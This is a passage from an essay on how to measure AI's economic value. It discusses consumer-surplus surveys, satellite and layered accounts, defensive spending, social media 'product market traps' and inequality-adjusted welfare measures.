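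This can distort GDP-B's growth as well as its level. Suppose someone replaces a $200 camera that was worth $250 to them with a free one that is just as good, and spends the $200 on something else. They are $200 better off, but GDP-B rises by $250 because it never included the $50 surplus on the old camera and so does not subtract it. GDP-B would also overstate the gain from a chatbot that replaces a paid tutor or reference books.

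Some economists object that advertising already pays for free services. A United Nations guidance note for national accountants explains that GDP includes these services through the prices of the advertised products, but doesn't show households' use of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that advertisers pay for the number of views, regardless of how much each viewer enjoys the content. An earlier paper, *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Gannamaneni, 2018), compares Google's advertising revenue of about $36 billion in 2011 with an estimate by Hal Varian, who was Google's chief economist, that its consumer surplus was between $65 billion and $150 billion. Users also give up data and attention, but willingness to accept (WTA) already allows for that, because someone who hates the adverts will accept less money to stop using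 the service.

The lack of real payments in the AI survey is a more serious weakness, although it is not clear which way this biases the result. Collis reports that valuations of Facebook with real payments were 3.5 times the hypothetical ones. If the same ratio held for AI, the median would be about $40 a month, close to Facebook's. But the ratio comes from a single product, and I see little reason to expect it to hold for AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that any bias is probably similar in each survey, so the changes between surveys are more reliable than the levels. I find this reasonable for surveys a few months apart, but less so over many years in which people get used to depending on AI.

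AI use at work creates a risk of double counting, and 48.6 per cent of respondents use AI for their jobs. A freelance translator who earns an extra $300 a month with a chatbot has good reason to refuse $200 to give it up, but her extra earnings may already be part of GDP, in which case adding her WTA would count them twice. If she uses the time saved to go home early, GDP misses the benefit, so there is no double counting. The survey did not separate these cases, and a better one could ask only about personal use. A large WTA also doesn't show that a person is glad the product exists, since they may want it only because everyone else has it.

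### Treating users as producers

Coyle and Nguyen (2023) note in *Free Digital Products and Aggregate Economic Measurement* that there is no consensus on how to account for free digital products. In *Accounting for Free Digital Services and Household Production*, Schreyer (2019) proposes keeping the survey valuations but recording them elsewhere in the accounts. He starts from the gap between Facebook's advertising revenue, about $25 per user in 2017, and the $500 at which Americans valued the service. (The $25 is a worldwide average, so the gap for American users was probably smaller.) He argues that a profit-seeking company would have charged a fee if users really valued its service that highly. He concludes that the $500 is the value of the leisure people produce for themselves with Facebook, a computer and their own time, rather than the value of Facebook's service itself.

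That argument is not entirely convincing, because a company cannot charge every user exactly what the service is worth to them, and a fee would drive away some of the people who make a social network worth joining. But the accounting is useful even without it. Schreyer subtracts $6.58 for the use of the device from the $506 a year and divides the rest by the 243 hours an average user spends on the site. This gives $2.05 for an hour of leisure, well below any market wage, so the survey valuation looks modest by this standard.

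He then adds this household output to GDP to form an "Extended Measure of Activity". From 2004 to 2017, its annual growth is between 0.04 percentage points lower and about 0.2 points higher than that of real GDP. The range depends on how much better Facebook becomes for each user when more people join, which nobody has measured. Labour productivity growth changes more, falling from 1.17 per cent a year to between −0.14 and 0.09 per cent, because if time on Facebook produces output, it also counts as work. Using GDP-B to calculate productivity will show much higher growth, because it adds the benefits of free services but ignores the hours people put into them.

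Schreyer would keep these estimates in a satellite account, which is published officially beside GDP. His main reason is that GDP already leaves out cooking and care for relatives, which have a better claim to count as production. He cites a test by the economist Margaret Reid, under which an activity is productive if a person could pay someone else to do it. Enjoying Facebook fails this test because nobody can pay another person to do it for them. He also worries that people would lose trust in statistics that showed they were better off than they thought, especially if the same price indexes were used to set their pensions. Schwartz (2025) has since followed his approach with experimental quarterly and annual estimates, also outside GDP.

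AI fits Reid's test much better than social media does. In the March 2026 survey, 55 per cent of users asked chatbots for practical guidance, 54 per cent for help with writing and 40 per cent for technical help, while only 22 per cent used them for chat, games or other self-expression. People already pay tutors, editors and programmers for much of that help. Someone who drafts a complaint to their landlord with a free chatbot is doing unpaid work at home, much like cooking dinner, so a household account could value the letter at what a paid writer would charge. Statisticians would not need to survey people on what they would accept to give up AI, but they would still have to find out how many such letters people write and how good they are.

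## Harms, distribution and broader measures of wellbeing

The $172 billion value that American users place on generative AI covers only benefits. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that their survey is not a full welfare analysis because it leaves out effects such as "digital addiction" and the loss of expertise. Harms are harder to price than benefits, and GDP counts some of the spending caused by harms as output.

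### Repairs, defences and intangible liabilities

Economists call spending defensive when it only prevents or repairs damage. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) mentions surveillance and cleaning up after cyberattacks as spending that may add to measured output without making life better.

Whether defensive spending raises GDP depends on who pays and how. Suppose AI makes phone scams more convincing, and a household starts paying $100 a year for fraud protection. If it spends $100 less on restaurant meals, GDP stays the same, but the household has fewer meals out and is probably no safer than it was before the scams. If it pays out of savings, GDP rises. When a bank buys the same protection, it is an intermediate input, like the flour a baker buys. The bank may raise its fees to cover the cost, but real GDP won't rise as long as the price index records the increase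 as inflation. The complaint that damage raises GDP therefore applies most strongly to spending by households and governments, whose purchases are mostly final.

Statisticians could subtract defensive spending, much as Kuznets wanted to subtract armaments, but it is hard to know where they should stop, since heating defends against cold and most medicine defends against illness. Subtracting the spending would also fail to measure the harm, which comes from the scams. Once the scams exist, buying protection makes the household better off, and the scams also hurt people who never buy any.

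Brookings' *Counting AI* uses the term "intangible liabilities", the counterpart of intangible capital, for damage that AI may cause outside the accounts, and lists cyber risk, loss of privacy and the erosion of intellectual property. It gives a figure only for cyber risk. Companies with high exposure to cyberattacks had stock returns about 0.33 per cent a month lower than more secure companies, or roughly 4 per cent a year. This is a loss to shareholders from cyber risk in general, so it doesn't show how much AI adds to that risk. It also leaves out what customers lose when a company leaks their data.

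Intellectual property is a less clear case. AI companies have trained models on copyrighted text, code and images, often without clear permission, and creators argue that this takes value from them. GDP records some of their losses. If a family would have paid an illustrator $200 for a portrait and now generates one free, GDP includes the $200 fall in the illustrator's sales but not the family's gain. It also leaves out the pictures nobody will draw in future if illustration stops paying. And because GDP is a gross measure, it doesn't subtract the fall in value of the illustrator's existing work.

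Brookings proposes a satellite account for AI that would subtract these liabilities from AI's uncounted benefits. However, the steps it sets out mostly measure use, and none would put a value on a data breach or a loss of privacy. The first step is a Generative AI Intensity Index, for which AI providers would report how much their models process, in a common unit based on tokens. Statisticians would combine these reports with surveys and break the results down by industry and region. Later, the national accounts would separately record AI equipment and research, AI services, changes in tasks at work, and chores that AI does at home.

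Korinek and McKelvey found that AI answers were getting about 2.2 times as long each year, so an index based on tokens could double without people relying on AI any more than before. The index could still be useful as an early warning. For example, a surge of AI use in legal services might prompt officials to plan retraining before unemployment rises.

### When consumer surplus misleads

Surveys of willingness to accept (WTA) rest on the assumptions that people know what a product does for them and that its value to them doesn't come from the harm of being left out. Experiments with social media cast doubt on both assumptions.

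Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) tested the first in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*. They recruited 2,743 American Facebook users and asked how much each would need to be paid to deactivate their account for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. About 61 per cent named a sum below $102. The researchers randomly assigned these people either to receive $102 to deactivate or to a control group that carried on as usual.

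People who left Facebook gained about an hour a day and spent some of it with friends and family. They knew less about the news, and their political views became less polarised. An index of their self-reported wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations, a small gain that would move a typical person from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. But the median user had asked for about $100 to quit, so a consumer surplus survey would have recorded quitting as a large loss, even though it made people slightly happier.

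After the month off, the group that had quit used Facebook about a fifth less than the control group, and the break lowered the value they placed on it by up to 14 per cent. Users had therefore somewhat overestimated what Facebook was worth to them, but most of the stated value remained. People may also want things from Facebook that don't make them happier, such as news.

Lack of self-control is another reason to doubt the valuations. In *Digital addiction* (2026), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song report that many people spend more time on social media than they would like. They estimate that addiction drives about a third of social media use, according to The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—Understanding the costs of social media* (2026).

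In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) tested the second assumption with more than 1,000 US college students. They asked the students to value four weeks of TikTok or Instagram in three situations, with real money at stake. In the table, a positive figure is the average payment users wanted for quitting, and a negative figure is what they would pay to make it happen.

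| Who deactivates | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | $55 | $47 |
| The student, while others on campus are also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| The student and everyone else taking part on campus | −$24 | −$6 |

Sixty per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users put a negative value on the app when everyone would quit together. With non-users included, the averages fell to −$43 and −$9. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people feel pressure to use a product because others use it, although they would prefer that it did not exist. The $55 is the difference between being on TikTok and being one of the few who are not, and TikTok itself has made being off the app worse. GDP-B would record a gain of $55 per user, although the average user considers the app's existence a loss of $24.

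The students gave no sign of wanting to get rid of navigation apps, so the result isn't just a dislike of technology companies. One reason for caution is that, in the working paper *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), the researchers promised to carry out the shared shutdown only if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, and participants put the chance of this at about 45 per cent. Those who thought it more likely gave even more negative values, however, so disbelief probably didn't create the result. A more puzzling reason is that only 33 per cent of TikTok users said, when asked directly, that they would prefer a world without the app, although 60 per cent put a negative value on it. The large gap between the values people put on quitting alone and quitting together ($79 for TikTok and $53 for Instagram) is firmer evidence than the exact number of people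 who want the apps gone.

### Could AI be a trap?

AI tools would be a trap only if other people's use of them made non-users worse off, by enough to outweigh the benefits of using them. This is plausible when people compete for a fixed number of places. If every job applicant uses a chatbot to improve their cover letter, the number of jobs stays the same, but anyone who writes their own may fall behind. A trap is much less plausible when someone asks a chatbot why their boiler is making a noise, because this is unlikely to leave anyone else worse off.

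Competition between sellers complicates the test. If AI makes translation cheaper, most translators may wish it did not exist, while their customers welcome the lower prices. A survey of translators alone would make AI look like a trap even if society gained from it overall.

Some theoretical work describes how sensible individual choices about AI could leave everyone worse off. In *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (2024), people leave a forum where humans answer questions and use a chatbot instead. If the developer stops training the chatbot, its answers get worse, but by then the forum has too few users to be worth returning to. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) makes a similar argument about models that learn from the output of earlier models and become less accurate and less varied. Both arguments depend on AI getting worse, and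 so far it has kept improving.

Nobody seems to have published a version of the Bursztyn experiment for AI tools, though it would not be hard to run one. Researchers could ask students how much money they would accept to give up chatbots for a term, and then how much they would accept or pay for everyone on their course, including them, to do so. The existing AI surveys ask only about quitting alone, so they cannot detect a trap in which people use a tool they would prefer nobody used.

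### Distribution and work

Even if AI's benefits are real, people may lose as workers what they gain as consumers, as Mokyr worries. Ruan imagines two firms that install identical AI systems, halve the human hours needed for each unit of output and increase their profits. The first quickly lays off staff and gives most of the gains to shareholders. The second shares the profits and shortens the working week. The two firms would score about equally on ordinary productivity and financial measures.

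In *Beyond GDP?*, Charles Jones and Peter Klenow (2016) developed a measure that can capture some of this difference by combining consumption, leisure, life expectancy and inequality. They imagine a person who doesn't know whose life in a country they will get. The measure scales consumption in a reference country, here the United States, until that person would be equally happy to live in either place. By this measure, France had about 92 per cent of the US level of welfare, although its income per person was only about two-thirds as high, because the French lived longer, worked less and had less inequality.

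If leisure and lifespan stay the same, the formula is short:

change in welfare = change in log average consumption − ½ × change in σ²

Here σ² is the variance of log consumption across people, a measure of inequality. The formula assumes that a 10 per cent rise in consumption adds the same amount to anyone's wellbeing, so an extra dollar matters more to the poor. It also assumes that consumption follows a log-normal distribution, a common approximation in which a few people spend far more than most.

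Suppose AI raises average consumption by 10 per cent. This adds log 1.1, or 0.095, to welfare. If the variance also rises from 0.30 to 0.50, the added inequality subtracts half of 0.20, or 0.10, so welfare falls by 0.005, about half a per cent. If average consumption rose from $100 to $110 a day, the median person's consumption would fall from about $86.10 to $85.70. The rise in variance is a big increase in inequality, equivalent to a rise in the Gini index from about 0.30 to 0.38 (zero means perfect equality).

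The result also depends on how much the measure penalises inequality. Economists describe this with a number called inequality aversion, which Jones and Klenow's formula in effect sets at 1. Other values give very different answers for the same change:

| Inequality aversion | Change in welfare |
|---|---|
| 0 (only the average matters) | +10% |
| 0.5 | +4.6% |
| 1 (Jones and Klenow) | −0.5% |
| 2 | −9.9% |

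Choosing between the rows is a moral judgement about how much a gain for the rich should count, so no statistic can settle which row is right.

The measure's treatment of leisure is a more serious weakness in a heavily automated economy. It counts all time without work as leisure, whether or not the person wants to work. If AI put a tenth of workers out of a job and the government fully replaced their lost income, measured welfare would rise, because consumption would hold steady and leisure would increase. Russell and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that unemployment is not the same as leisure. A better version would have to separate people who choose shorter hours from people who can't find work, and estimate how much losing a job harms people beyond the lost pay.

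### One number, a dashboard or layers of accounts

Jones and Klenow's measure is a composite, a single number that combines several parts of life. Its weights come partly from economists' assumptions and partly from evidence on how people trade off money, time and the risk of death. The UN's Human Development Index, another composite, weights health, education and income equally, which is simple but, according to the United Nations' *Counting What Counts* (2026), "essentially arbitrary". A composite can help voters judge whether a country has done better over ten years. It is less useful for setting a budget, because a fall in the total doesn't show which part of life got worse.

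*Counting What Counts*, by an independent expert group led by the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig, mainly proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators. These include household income, life expectancy, unpaid care work, underused labour, loneliness, life satisfaction, the wealth share of the richest 1 per cent and greenhouse gas emissions. The group calls it "myopic" to judge AI only by its contribution to GDP, but the dashboard has no indicator specific to AI. The closest is the share of people with computer skills, which the group admits doesn't fully capture digital opportunities and risks.

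A dashboard has no explicit weights. The experts chose the indicators, governments can adapt them, and ministers decide which matter most. This suits decisions about budgets and public services, where officials need to know whether health or housing is the problem, but it also makes it easy for a government to emphasize the indicators that improved. Several indicators also appear two to four years late, so a dashboard published in early 2026 could have contained figures from before ChatGPT's release.

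The group also wanted a headline number but could not agree on one. One option was household income adjusted for inequality, and another would also reduce the score for poor results in areas such as health and the environment. For most of those areas, nobody has yet worked out weights that reflect what people want.

Governments have the same disagreement. According to the United Nations (2026), they broadly welcomed the proposals in May 2026 but worried about missing data, weak statistical offices and the cost. A paper circulated in September, after more than 160 submissions, recorded that some wanted no headline number, some wanted a few, and others wanted a single index. In November the diplomats leading the talks released a plan for further consultations, which should lead to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. Some countries already use similar indicators. Mexico has matched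 21 of the 31 to its own data, and the UK tracks 59 wellbeing indicators through the Treasury's guidance on appraising public spending.

Ruan's August 2026 paper proposes layered accounts instead. GDP and the other conventional accounts form the first layer. The second describes how people are doing, from their health and finances to their relationships and spiritual life. The third shows who gains and loses, and whether anyone has fallen below a basic minimum. The fourth traces whether AI investment has improved lives, and the fifth records risks and the state of long-term assets such as trust and nature. Unlike in a composite index, gains elsewhere could not make up for pushing people below a minimum.

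Ruan wants democratic and professional bodies to set the weights and minimums, with affected people taking part, and warns against leaving this to AI developers. The accounts could guide government decisions about buying AI systems or taxing the profits from them. The fourth layer would be the most useful for AI and the hardest to produce. A hospital can introduce a system on some wards first and compare them with the rest, but a whole country has no comparison group without AI. The proposal is still conceptual and has no estimates for any country. Some of what it would record, such as a "collective expansion of consciousness", may never have a measure that most people accept.

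### Which decisions need which measure

| Decision | Most useful measure |
|---|---|
| How much to spend in a recession | GDP and employment |
| How much a government can tax and borrow | GDP, split into wages, profits and other income |
| Whether a free AI tool benefits its users | Surplus surveys that also ask about everyone quitting, plus wellbeing experiments |
| Where to offer retraining | AI use and changes in tasks, by industry and region |
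| How to share the gains from automation | Income and consumption across the population |
| How to divide a budget between services | A dashboard |
| Whether to buy a particular AI system | A comparison of outcomes with and without it |

The top two rows give the main reasons for keeping GDP. Ruan, who rejects it as a measure of value, still calls it indispensable for judging taxable capacity, debt and the business cycle. A country with $100 billion of debt and a GDP of $100 billion has a debt ratio of 100 per cent. If statisticians added $10 billion of consumer surplus from free chatbots to GDP, the ratio would fall to 91 per cent, but the government would have no more money to repay its lenders, because it can't tax a benefit that nobody pays for. Managing demand also requires a frequent measure of spending and production, because factories and restaurants need paying customers to stay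 open, however satisfied people are with free services.

If AI moves income from wages to profits, GDP may stay the same while tax revenue falls, since many countries tax wages more heavily. The UN group notes that lenders and aid agencies use GDP to decide which countries qualify for cheap loans, and it wants governments to discuss adding broader measures. Broader measures would help identify which countries need help, since a country can have a fairly high GDP per person and very poor health. They are less useful for deciding how much debt a country can carry, because it has to make the repayments out of its income.
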